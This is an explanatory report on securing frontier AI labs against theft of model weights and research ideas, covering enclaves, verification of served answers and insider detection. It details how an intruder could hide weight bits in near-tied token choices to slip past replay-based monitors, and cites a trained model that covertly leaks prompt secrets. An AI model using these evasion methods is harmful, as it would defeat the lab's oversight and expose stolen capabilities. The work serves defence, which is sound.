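Suppose Dr Chen, the data researcher in RAND's example, wants to find out how the model represents computer code internally. Her program must run in the enclave because it needs to read the weights. She writes it outside, because the draft bans interactive programming inside. The lab tests the program and signs it cryptographically, and the enclave's machines run only signed programs. The program may produce gigabytes of measurements, so the lab summarizes them inside the enclave and sends only the summary out through the capped line. An intruder using Dr Chen's account could also submit a program, but it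 would have to pass the same tests, and its output would have to leave through the same capped line.

Labs can save capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Any checks of that reasoning for signs of danger would then have to run inside the enclave. The draft also suggests that the best model could send out only experiment plans, and less capable models in the wider network would carry them out. This would help with the 1,000 agents but somewhat reduce quality.

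Each enclave has to fit in one building. A lab may have several enclaves but may not network them directly, and any data too large for the capped line has to travel under guard on encrypted storage devices. This rule removes a weak point in ordinary data centres, where a lab regularly copies weights between sites and a theft might look like another routine copy.

The cap does not protect small secrets. At 19 kilobits per second, an intruder could send out a one-page description of the training team's secret recipe in a little over a second. The cap also does not stop an intruder from querying the model through a stolen account. Greenblatt considers this much less harmful than losing the weights, but a spy could learn a great deal before the lab noticed.

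### Weights that only the chip can read

The enclave's servers are still a weak point. A server has a main processor, which runs the operating system, and several accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. Someone who controls the main processor can usually read the accelerators' memory. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that prevent the rest of the server from accessing that memory.

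The manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator. Before the lab sends any weights, the accelerator uses the key to prove which chip it is and that it is running approved firmware (its built-in software). The weights arrive encrypted. The accelerator blocks the main processor from the relevant memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation, and encrypts everything that must stay secret before letting the main processor back in. Accelerators also encrypt what they send to one another. An intruder who controlled the whole operating system would see only encrypted data.

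Current chips do not fully meet these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, locking memory and checking code still depend on a protected area in the main processor, according to the draft. Manufacturers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks, such as probing, even though the weights have to be unencrypted inside the chip while it works. No current product prevents an intruder from combining individually harmless operations to extract the weights.

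The draft describes two possible remedies for this last gap. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, as a research design called Ascend-CC does. Or the lab could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of those leaks anything. The second remedy doesn't require the chipmaker's help, but it gives the lab's engineers more work. Closing the other gaps requires new chips, which take manufacturers years to design.

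For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research to rank possible projects. The group ranked hardware protection for running AI systems fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. In February 2026, Anthropic considered studying whether such hardware could protect a model throughout its development, according to *Previous goals*, an archive of its security plans. By April it had chosen two other projects.

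### What the lab gives up

The biggest drawback of capping outgoing data may be that it hinders training. Labs increasingly want to spread one training run over several sites, because a single site may not have enough electricity or chips. The sites then have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and a full update can be as large as the model itself. If the cap is low enough that sending the model out would take 48 years, sending one uncompressed update of that size would take about as long. The draft says that training across sites may become infeasible. It offers one speculative alternative, in which the sites work separately and couriers carry the updates between them once a day. It lists the problem among its main open questions.

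Research inside an enclave would also be slower. A programmer can now fix a typing error and try again within seconds, but in an enclave the corrected program would need a new round of tests and another signature. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by October 2026 the company had built prototypes of isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. Anthropic has not published the results. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but in October it said it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not include matching physical security, so they probably show more about the lost productivity than about how well isolation would protect the weights.

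The strictest version also rules out serving customers, since a network with no outside connections cannot answer their questions. The draft accepts this because it is mainly for labs that are close to automating their own research, and whose best models would make the company more money by working internally than by serving customers. Such a lab could keep its newest model in an enclave and sell access to an older one. The older model's answers would still go out over the internet, and an intruder could hide pieces of its weights in them. A slow connection would make that theft take longer, but to detect it the lab would need something like inference verification, which checks the answers. A watermark in the weights could at least identify a stolen copy.

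## Can a lab detect weights hidden in a model's ordinary answers?

An intruder who controls a machine that serves the model can hide pieces of the weights in its answers by choosing certain words. Where two words fit a sentence equally well, one can stand for a 0 and the other for a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account receives the answers and reads off the digits, while anyone else sees normal prose. Security researchers call this steganography, hiding a message inside a harmless one.

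A lab that sells access to a model cannot block this route, because it has to send its customers answers. Reading the answers won't help much, because each one is a sensible reply to its question. To notice anything, the lab has to know which words the model should have chosen, which it can find out by running the same question again on its own copy of the model.

Ideally, the server would prove mathematically that it had computed each answer correctly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a seven-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow for a chatbot. Inference verification is a substitute that requires less computation. A trusted machine repeats a sample of the answers, and the lab compares the results.

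### Replaying an answer

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In most current serving software, a program called the sampler then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total, which is why the same question can get different answers. A starting number, called the seed, determines the noise. If the lab records the seed, the question and the answer, a second machine can work out which token the sampler should have picked at each step.

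The second machine reads the question and the recorded answer together, calculates the scores at every position in one pass, adds the noise, and compares the winning tokens with those the customer received. It does not write the answer again, because a single different word would change everything after it. Reading is often three to five times as fast as writing, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

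The lab also needs to check only a small sample of answers. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The selection has to be unpredictable, or the intruder would hide data only in answers that nobody will check.

Rounding keeps the replay from being exact, so a single mismatch does not prove that something is wrong. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a server changes the order of its additions depending on how many customers' questions it is handling at once. Usually this makes no difference, because one token leads by a wide margin. But if "sofa" has a total of 7.312 and "chair" has 7.311, the replay may put "chair" ahead, and a server that is working correctly will seem to have sent the wrong word. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues,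 more than 98 per cent of tokens matched, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates.

An intruder can hide data in these near-ties. If the lab would accept k different tokens at some position, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ k bits, which is zero for one acceptable token, one for two, and two for four. Adding up these limits over all positions gives an upper limit on how much the answer can leak, whatever code the intruder uses.

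In November 2025, five researchers, four of whom also worked on *DiFR*, proposed using this method against weight theft. For Qwen3-30B, an open 30-billion-parameter model, they estimated that a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the channel's capacity, which would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. If a lab sends out 1,000 GB of text a day and all of it could carry stolen data, a 1 TB model could be stolen in a day. With the usable share below 0.5 per cent, less than 5 GB could get out each day, and the theft would take more than 200 days.

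The factor of 200 overstates the method's benefit, because "capacity" here means a free choice from the whole vocabulary at every position, or about 17 bits per token. A thief who used all of that would be sending gibberish, which a simple filter would catch. Brown and colleagues assumed that a thief whose text has to look normal can hide up to 5 bits per word, or nearly 4 per token. Verification reduces this to about 0.09 bits per token, so it slows a realistic thief by a factor closer to 45.

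The slowdown also depends on what people ask the model. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, measured a slowdown of 146 on Qwen3-30B with ordinary requests, but only 60 to 118 across six models with requests chosen to make the answers less predictable.

### What the intruder must not control

This intruder is stronger than the one with a few staff accounts, because the serving machines are among those a lab guards best. Even so, the method works only if the intruder can't tamper with the trusted machine or the record of what customers received. A compromised server could log one answer and send another, so the record has to come from the gateway between the servers and the internet.

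The trusted machine holds a copy of the weights, which makes it another target, but it is easier to protect than a serving machine because it doesn't have to be fast or handle customer requests. It only needs to send out a verdict, so the lab can make its outgoing connection extremely slow. A cautious lab could have two separate teams each build a trusted machine. The lab could also run an older version of the software on these machines, from before the suspected break-in.

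Replay can miss an intruder who has altered the model. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes an attack in which a model has been trained to take secrets from its prompts and hide them in its answers. If the trusted machine runs the same altered weights, it will produce the same words, and the replay will show no mismatch. The lab therefore needs to load that machine from a clean copy of the model stored elsewhere.

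A lab could try to remove the rounding differences so that an intruder could no longer hide weights in near-ties. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeat runs on NVIDIA chips gave results identical to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, the same software and number format, and the same division of the model among chips. The number of questions processed together could still change the result, so the repeat run would have to match that too. Matching all these conditions is awkward for a lab that serves customers from several clouds with different hardware.

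Special software can make each result independent of the other questions in the batch, but it may be slow. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed this treatment cut the whole batch's output by 56 per cent. The software also doesn't always work. *Vosti* (2026) found mismatches in the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, and presents a new system designed to avoid them. For now, a lab probably has to plan for some mismatches even when nothing is hidden in the answers.

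### Adding up weak evidence

Honest mismatches make it hard to decide when to raise an alarm. The original proposal sorted tokens into three classes. A token is safe if rounding could plausibly explain it. Any other token is suspicious if it is among the model's highest-scoring choices before the noise is added, and dangerous if it ranks lower. The proposal's false-positive rate of under 0.01 per cent covers only honest tokens classed as dangerous. Up to another 0.5 per cent of honest tokens could be classed as suspicious.

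The false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent applies to each token. In later tests on Qwen3-30B, an answer had about 280 tokens, so 250 answers had about 70,000. About seven of those would be false positives at a rate of 0.01 per cent, and about seventy at 0.1 per cent. At either rate, a lab that raised an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous would almost certainly have a false alarm within 250 answers.

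*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested that rule on four open models. The rule raised an alarm on 98.4 to 100 per cent of honest streams of 250 answers. It also missed every thief who did not know the seed, because such a thief picks from the model's most probable tokens, which never count as dangerous. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier team, who had left each lab to decide how to combine the evidence.

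A patient thief leaves too little evidence in any one answer, so the lab has to pool it across many, which the new test does with a running score. For each answer, the trusted machine records any mismatches and the gap between the two highest totals at each one. At a gap of 0.001 the totals are nearly tied and the mismatch is probably due to rounding, but a mismatch at a gap of 2 is hard to explain that way. Counting the answers that contain a mismatch would be nearly useless, since 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one.

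The test therefore asks seven yes-or-no questions about each answer: does it contain a mismatch at a gap of at least this size, for seven sizes starting at zero? The lab sets the sizes with 125 honest answers and uses another 125 to estimate how often honest answers produce a "yes". Each question has its own score, which starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

new score = old score × [1 + λ(A − q)]

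Here A is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", q is a cautious upper limit on how often honest answers produce a "yes", and λ is the size of a bet that the next answer will be a "yes". The test sets λ using only earlier answers.

Suppose q is 10 per cent. At the largest bet the rule allows, λ is 5, so a "yes" multiplies the score by 5.5 and a "no" halves it. On honest traffic, a 10 per cent chance of 5.5 and a 90 per cent chance of 0.5 average out to 1, so the score does not tend to rise. If a thief causes a "yes" in half the answers, each "yes" and "no" together multiply the score by 2.75, and it passes 200 after about a dozen answers.

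The lab raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a one-in-200 chance of ever reaching $200, however long the game goes on, and the same mathematics applies here. The lab can therefore check after every answer with at most a 0.5 per cent chance that honest traffic ever sets off the alarm. Another 0.5 per cent covers the risk that the calibration answers were unusually clean and made q too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

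Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test against a thief who knows the seed and one who does not. Without the seed, the thief cannot predict where near-ties will occur after the noise is added, so many of the altered tokens are mismatches at wide gaps. A thief with the seed can limit the changes to near-ties.

| Model | Thief without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Thief with the seed: highest rate tested, in bits per token | Streams caught within 250 answers at that rate |
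|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The test caught the thief without the seed in every stream and raised no false alarms on honest streams. Results for the thief with the seed varied a lot. On Qwen3-32B, the test caught a thief sending 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers, but at 0.010 bits per token it raised an alarm in only 5.6 per cent of streams. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught the thief with the seed.

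The two models on which the thief mostly escaped detection, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token. This may be why about 1.7 per cent of their tokens mismatched on honest traffic, against about 0.5 per cent for the other two models. Frequent mismatches on honest traffic make a thief harder to detect. But four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

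Part of the weakness comes from the small calibration set. Even if none of the 125 honest answers produced a "yes" to a given question, the cautious limit q would be 5.6 per cent, and a thief who caused a "yes" in one answer out of twenty would stay below it. With 12,500 honest answers, which a lab serving millions of customers could easily collect, the limit would fall to 0.06 per cent. The lab would gain more by keeping the seed away from the serving machine, for example by sampling on a small isolated machine, because every thief without the seed was caught.

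Calibration is a bigger problem for a lab that adopts the strong form of the assumption. The 1 per cent bound holds only if the calibration answers come from a server known to be clean. If an intruder was already altering words by then, the lab would record the resulting mismatches as normal noise. The safest approach is probably to calibrate on newly installed machines with the same hardware and software, under a realistic load. The load matters because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues processed one question at a time, and a busy server may well produce more mismatches without any tampering than theirs did.

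The lab also has to decide which answers to group into one stream. In the tests, every answer in a thief's stream carried hidden data. On a real server, the thief's accounts might receive only one answer in 500, and their mismatches would be lost among everyone else's. Scoring each account separately avoids this, but with 100 million accounts, a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one could mean half a million false alarms.

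Raising the threshold helps, and it delays the alarm only slightly because the score grows by multiplication. In the example above, a threshold a million times higher would add only about 27 answers to the delay. Differences between customers are a harder problem. Someone who only asks for poems may produce more near-ties than the mix of requests in the calibration set, in which case the promised bound would not hold for that account.

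### How much could still get out?

Verification slows the theft by limiting how much data the model's answers can hide, while compression speeds it up by reducing how much the thief has to send. The table combines both effects for a 1 TB model.

| Stolen item | Rate of leakage | Time or text needed | What the calculation assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.5% of 1,000 GB a day | 200 days | The thief receives every answer the lab sends and always leaks at the ceiling |
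| Model compressed to 1/16 | 0.5% of 1,000 GB a day | 12.5 days | The same, and the thief can repair the damaged copy |
| Whole model | 0.03 bits per token | About 270 trillion tokens | The thief has the seed and stays unnoticed far beyond 250 answers |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 0.03 bits per token | Fewer than 9,000 tokens | The thief has the seed, and the model is as noisy as Qwen3-30B-A3B |

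The 12.5-day figure assumes that a thief collects every answer a lab sends to all its customers, which few thieves could do. If a frontier model behaved like the small models in these tests, verification would lengthen the theft through 200,000 false accounts from 375 days to about 45 years. At the highest leak rate that Kezins measured, 0.29 bits per token, the theft would take about 13 years.

At four bytes per token, a lab that sends out 1,000 GB a day would need nearly three years to produce the 270 trillion tokens in the third row, or about two months with compression to 1/16. Nobody has tested whether a thief could go unnoticed for that long. A thief whose mismatches stay below the limit q might, because running the test for longer does not help if it registers nothing unusual.

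Verification offers little protection against the theft of an encryption key, because a key can be leaked in about 9,000 tokens. At 280 tokens per answer, that is about 32 answers, which one customer could easily receive in a day or two. If the thief has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights by some other route, the key can be worth as much as the whole model. The lab should therefore make sure that the serving machines never hold the keys to its backups.

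Both rows at 0.03 bits also assume that the accomplice can decode the message. In these tests, decoding required the model's probabilities for its top candidates as well as the text. Anthropic's interface does not supply those probabilities, according to Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues. The tested code would therefore fail there, but a thief could switch to a slower code that needs only the text.

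### Marks that identify a stolen copy

If the weights get out anyway, the lab may still be able to recognise them. A forensic watermark is a pattern of small changes to the weights that the owner can find later. Brown and colleagues used one to hide a 128-bit label recording when and where a copy was in use. They spread the label over randomly chosen weights in one layer and added an error-correcting code, so they could read it even after some of its bits had changed. Calculating the mark took a tenth of a second, so a lab could give each server its own label and renew it often.

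They then trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to adapt it. Fewer than 3 per cent of the bits changed, and the researchers still recovered the whole label. This was a mild test, since the thief in their compression experiment repaired the model with a billion tokens, over 800 times as many. They also marked only one layer and did not try to remove the mark.

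Other schemes have survived somewhat rougher treatment. The mark in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) was still detectable after compression to four bits per weight and after the removal of some of the model's neurons. *EditMark* (2025) reports a mark that stayed largely intact through one round of further training and had some resistance to four-bit compression. But a thief who follows the recipe of Brown and colleagues would compress the weights much further, to about one bit each. A thief with copies from two servers could also find the labels by looking for places where the copies differ.

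The lab can read a label only if it gets hold of the stolen weights, which it will not do if a state secretly runs the model on its own computers. The label is more likely to help if a copy turns up on a public website or a defector brings one out. Investigators would then know from the label's date and place which server to examine and when the intruder was there, even if the lab had deleted its logs from that time.

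## Can a lab tell when an idea has been stolen?

A thief who steals a model has to take the file, along with any label hidden in it, but an idea can be stolen without taking a file. Someone who has read how a training method works can explain it to a rival in different words, leaving the lab's own copy intact.

Limits on outgoing data do not help much. A connection slow enough to keep a model from being copied out for years would still let a one-page recipe through in about a second, and many ideas never cross the network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which friendly hackers tried to pick up sensitive information only by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. In 2014, researchers at MIT recovered speech from video of objects, such as a crisp packet, vibrating with the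 sound. Researchers who change jobs also take what they remember with them.

A lab can look for signs of theft in its records of who opened what, or in what its rivals do next. The best-documented case shows that a company can miss a lot in its own records.

### Nineteen months at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where it trains AI models. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), alleges that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The Wire China, which covered the trial, puts the total at more than 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors said 2,425 contained trade secrets. Even at a megabyte a page, 14,000 pages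 would take up 14 gigabytes, or 0.4 per cent of the size of the 1.8-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.

Google had software that was supposed to catch such uploads by looking for signs that a file was confidential, such as its authors' names or the internal folder it came from. Ding copied text and screenshots into the notes app on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which no longer carried those signs. Meanwhile he accepted a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded his own.

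In December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator phoned him, and he took the call in China at one in the morning. Ding said he was not planning to leave Google and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, so the investigator closed the case. Three weeks later, somebody outside Google told the company that Ding had pitched his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google searched his earlier activity only after this tip, and found the other uploads 19 months after the first one.

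In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one day less than a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, according to MLex (*Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

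Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's finding that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding still went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with Google's resources, so a professional could presumably last longer. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, or had even opened them after the upload. The trial established that he took documents, but not that a competitor learned anything from them.

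### What would have caught Ding, and what would catch a spy?

Most monitoring of staff accounts compares each account's activity with its usual pattern and raises an alarm when something changes, such as a burst of downloads or a login from a new place. Ding did several things that this kind of monitoring could have caught. On the first day alone, he uploaded 129 PDFs. In December 2023, his intern was swiping Ding's badge at a Google office in California while Ding's laptop connected from China. The indictment describes an alert for this kind of mismatch, but Google failed to flag it, according to The Wire China.

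This method is weak because it depends on what counts as normal. Ding had taken copious notes since his first day, so copying documents into the notes app was nothing new for him. If an intruder already controls an account when the lab installs the software, the intruder's habits also become part of that account's normal pattern. Compulsory holidays, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for staff with high privileges, offer a simple test. While Dr Chen is on holiday and her laptop is locked away, nobody should be reading the data team's files from her account.

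File tracking works regardless of people's habits. The operating system tags each secret file and everything made from it, including copies, exports and notes. It then blocks anyone from saving tagged material anywhere the lab has not approved. This would probably have stopped Ding's PDFs, because the tag would have followed the text through the notes app. He also uploaded more than 4,000 screenshots, so the tag would have had to follow those too. A tag cannot follow text into a photograph of the screen or a reader's memory. Tags also spread to harmless files. If someone pastes one secret sentence into a weekly report, the whole report is tagged as secret, and so are the slides made from it. Staff who find half their files locked will ask for exemptions, which an intruder can use too.

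A lab with compartments can also watch for accounts that request material from several of them, or copy it to one place. Ding's files covered chips, network cards and the software that assigns work to them, so an alert for this might have gone off if Google had kept those subjects apart. Two days after he resigned, he tried to open many more internal documents, including some he had no permission to see. Such an alert is meant to catch that behavior, but by then he had been taking files for a year and a half. An intruder who reads only what Dr Chen normally reads would not trigger it.

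Other methods help trace a leak after it happens. A lab can give each reader a copy with its own fingerprint, such as slightly different spacing or wording. A canary trap changes the content itself. If a document has six details that can each take one of two forms, there are 64 versions, enough to give each of 50 readers a different one. When a copy turns up outside, the lab checks which version it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest slightly altering training recipes or parameter settings in this way.

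Paraphrasing the idea removes any fingerprint in the wording, so the lab has to alter details that a thief would bother to pass on. Colleagues rely on those details too, and an engineer who trains a model with a deliberately wrong setting could waste weeks and a lot of computing power. The lab could limit the false details to documents that nobody works from, such as summaries for executives, or tell the few people who will run the recipe the right values in person.

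Canary traps would not have exposed Ding, because Google could not see into his personal account. They also identify only the account whose copy leaked, which may not belong to the thief. If an intruder leaks Dr Chen's copy, the trap points to Dr Chen, who has done nothing wrong. After a match, the lab should therefore examine her account and laptop before accusing her.

Decoy files are probably the best of these methods against an intruder who only reads. A decoy has a tempting name but contains nothing that anyone needs for work, so opening it is suspicious even if the account otherwise looks normal. Ding might have opened one during his last search. But backup programs, AI assistants and curious colleagues may open decoys too, and an intruder who knows which files are decoys will avoid them. The Russian group that broke into Microsoft in 2023 searched for what the company knew about the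 group, so a lab should keep its list of decoys on paper.

### Five false alarms a day

Even a very good monitoring system mostly flags innocent people's accounts if intruders are rare. Suppose a lab has 5,000 accounts and an intruder controls one of them. Each day, the system has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the intruder's account and a 0.1 per cent chance of flagging each of the others. On average, it will flag the intruder's account 0.9 times a day, along with 4,999 × 0.001, or about five, other accounts. The chance that a flagged account is the intruder's is 0.9 / (0.9 + 5), or about 15 per cent.

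The next table varies both rates, still with one intruder among 5,000 accounts.

| Daily chance of flagging the intruder | Daily false-alarm rate per account | False alarms a day | Chance that a flagged account is the intruder's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 5 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.5 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 5 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.5 | 17% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 5 | 0.2% |

The lower rows are more realistic for a spy who imitates the account's owner. Every row assumes that there is an intruder to find. If the lab puts the chance of an intruder at only 18 per cent, the figure in the top row falls from 15 per cent to 3 per cent.

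A lab can do better by waiting for a second alarm. If the system has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the intruder each day, it will almost certainly do so at least twice in a week, while any of the lab's innocent accounts would be flagged twice in a week only about once every ten weeks. An account flagged twice in a week would then be the intruder's about nine times in ten. This works only if false alarms are independent, and often they are not. A researcher who has just changed projects or is working towards a deadline may look unusual every day for a fortnight. Waiting for a second alarm also does little against a careful spy. If the daily chance of a flag is 1 per cent, an account flagged twice in a week is the intruder's only about one time in fifty.

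Decoys do better on this measure, even though they seldom catch anyone. Suppose the intruder has a 2 per cent chance of opening a decoy on any given day, and each innocent account user has a one-in-100,000 chance. The lab then gets one false alarm every 20 days, and 29 per cent of its alarms are genuine, nearly twice the share with the 90 per cent monitor. Catching the intruder takes 50 days on average, which is slow but much faster than Google was in catching Ding.

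False alarms are even harder to manage at a large company. Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, according to testimony reported by The Wire China, so even one false alarm per million events would produce six a day. If each takes half a day to investigate, that is full-time work for three people, who will find that nearly every alarm has an innocent explanation and might come to expect one. Google's alarm about the 66 files was correct, but the investigator accepted Ding's explanation. A rule requiring investigators to review the account's past two years of uploads before closing such a case would have uncovered the theft three weeks sooner, without new software.

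### Could a rival's progress give the theft away?

Suppose the lab's secret recipe halves the cost of training, and a year later a foreign rival announces similar savings. A spy may have stolen the recipe, but at least three innocent or partly innocent explanations are also possible, and each would leave somewhat different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
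| Theft by an intruder | The rival repeats arbitrary details or planted errors | The rival's version differs in most details |
| Independent discovery | Published work was heading the same way, or several companies arrive at once | The rival repeats a planted error |
| Staff who moved | The rival recently hired somebody who knew the recipe | The rival knows things that the lab worked out after that person left |
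| Distillation | Linked accounts sent the lab's model huge numbers of questions | The rival knows about plans or designs that the model's answers do not reveal |

A rival's progress alone is weak evidence of theft. Suppose the lab thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance that the rival had stolen the recipe. Suppose also that a rival that had stolen it would announce such savings within a year 80 per cent of the time, and one that had not would do so 40 per cent of the time. After the announcement, the probability of theft is 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4), or 33 per cent. The lab should worry more than before, but independent discovery is still more likely.

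An arbitrary detail is much stronger evidence. If the rival's version also contains an odd choice that an independent team would make only one time in a hundred, the probability of theft rises to 98 per cent, provided that nobody carried the detail over in their head. Mapmakers have used the same reasoning, adding nonexistent streets to expose copyists. But the lab may not be able to see such a detail in a rival's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights, such as a subtle training trick, leave no sign that an outsider could observe. A state that uses a stolen recipe in a secret project will also not announce that it has done so.

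Outsiders can also misjudge how fast a rival is moving. DeepSeek reported that the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, which seemed astonishingly cheap. The figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A lab that compared $5.6 million with its own full budget might have concluded that DeepSeek had stolen something, even though part of the gap came from a difference in accounting.

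Staff who move between companies make theft harder to detect, because they can carry an idea without taking a document. In August 2022, the chairman of the start-up that was hiring Ding asked him whether material on Google's internal network was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that "knowledge is not" after a person leaves the job. Many engineers probably believe something similar. Even lawyers find it hard to separate a trade secret from ordinary experience, and former employees may not realise that what they know is secret.

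Companies that suspect a competitor of stealing their secrets have trouble proving it, even when they can name the employee who moved. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing secrets through engineers it had hired. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026, ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate secrets. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and still could not plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used confidential information. The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct, so it does not settle what any engineer may have taken.

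Apple alleges that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Apple knows who left and where they went, but a lab that suspects a foreign intelligence service has no such list, and no court can make the service hand over its files.

### Copying without breaking in

Distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities from its answers, without access to the lab's network. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused China-based AI companies of doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The same week, Anthropic said that since February it had detected and disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

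The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes several campaigns. The largest involved 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, or about 1.6 million a day if it ran for the full three months. Anthropic attributes it to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who wanted the model's step-by-step reasoning. The labs usually went through resellers that opened thousands of accounts with false names and fake or stolen credit cards. They also bought saved conversations from those resellers. In some cases, a lab secretly passed its own users' questions to Claude and kept the answers as training material.

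Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in explaining their progress this way. The agencies' warning supports that explanation, but it may be based partly on evidence from American labs. Still, a campaign of this size is much easier to detect than a stolen idea, because every question passes through the lab's own systems. The lab can look for accounts that share a payment card or send suspiciously similar questions. Conversations bought from a reseller are harder to trace, since the person who asked the questions may have been an ordinary customer.

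If Anthropic is right, rivals have less need for spies to copy what a released model can do. They may even learn something about how it reasons. But they can't learn from its answers how the lab halved its training costs, which experiments failed, or what it will build next. A rival that wants to overtake the lab needs that information more than another hundred million answers. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query, so if labs begin to keep their best models for internal use, rivals will have to rely more on spies and hiring.

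Distillation is therefore a good first explanation when a rival's model gains the same abilities as a lab's released model, but it doesn't explain well why a rival seems to know about a method the lab has not yet used in any product.

### Does watching the staff do more harm than the spy?

Many of these methods require a lab to watch its own employees. At ISL4, the level of protection meant for ordinary state operations, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have the lab combine records of building entry, travel and unusual meetings with the content of messages. Staff would report relationships that could expose them to pressure and submit papers and some online posts for review. Critics can fairly say that the best researchers will not put up with this, since someone with offers from several companies may choose one that does not read staff messages.

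Surveillance may also silence people who think the lab is doing something dangerous. Suppose five engineers on different teams meet to write an objection to the next training run. They exchange messages with people they rarely talk to, collect documents from several projects and perhaps call a lawyer. In monitoring data, this looks much like a spy ring. Even if nobody punishes the engineers, their colleagues will notice that the security team questioned them. At five false alarms a day, a lab of 5,000 people would have about 1,800 a year, more than one for every three employees.

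Those alarms might affect some staff more than others. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ended in 2022, brought a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, and rights groups criticised it. An investigator who has time to check only two of five flagged accounts might be tempted to pick the ones with Chinese names. That would be unfair to the staff and bad detective work, because an intruder with stolen logins could be using anyone's account.

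Supporters of monitoring can reply that a lab can protect its files without watching everyone's conversations. Decoys and file tags record what happens to documents, and the badge check needs only a door log and a laptop's location. The lab could let investigators read someone's messages only after one of these alarms, and only with approval from someone outside that person's chain of command. Good records can also protect staff. If a marked copy of the recipe leaks from Dr Chen's account, a log showing that the account was active while she was on holiday may clear her.

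This reply seems right for a spy who has taken over Dr Chen's account only to read. Such a spy has no reason to write messages, so reading everybody's messages would add little protection. Narrower monitoring would, however, miss some dishonest employees, such as one who uses the office chat to arrange the sale of a secret.

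## Could an intruder alter a model instead of stealing it?

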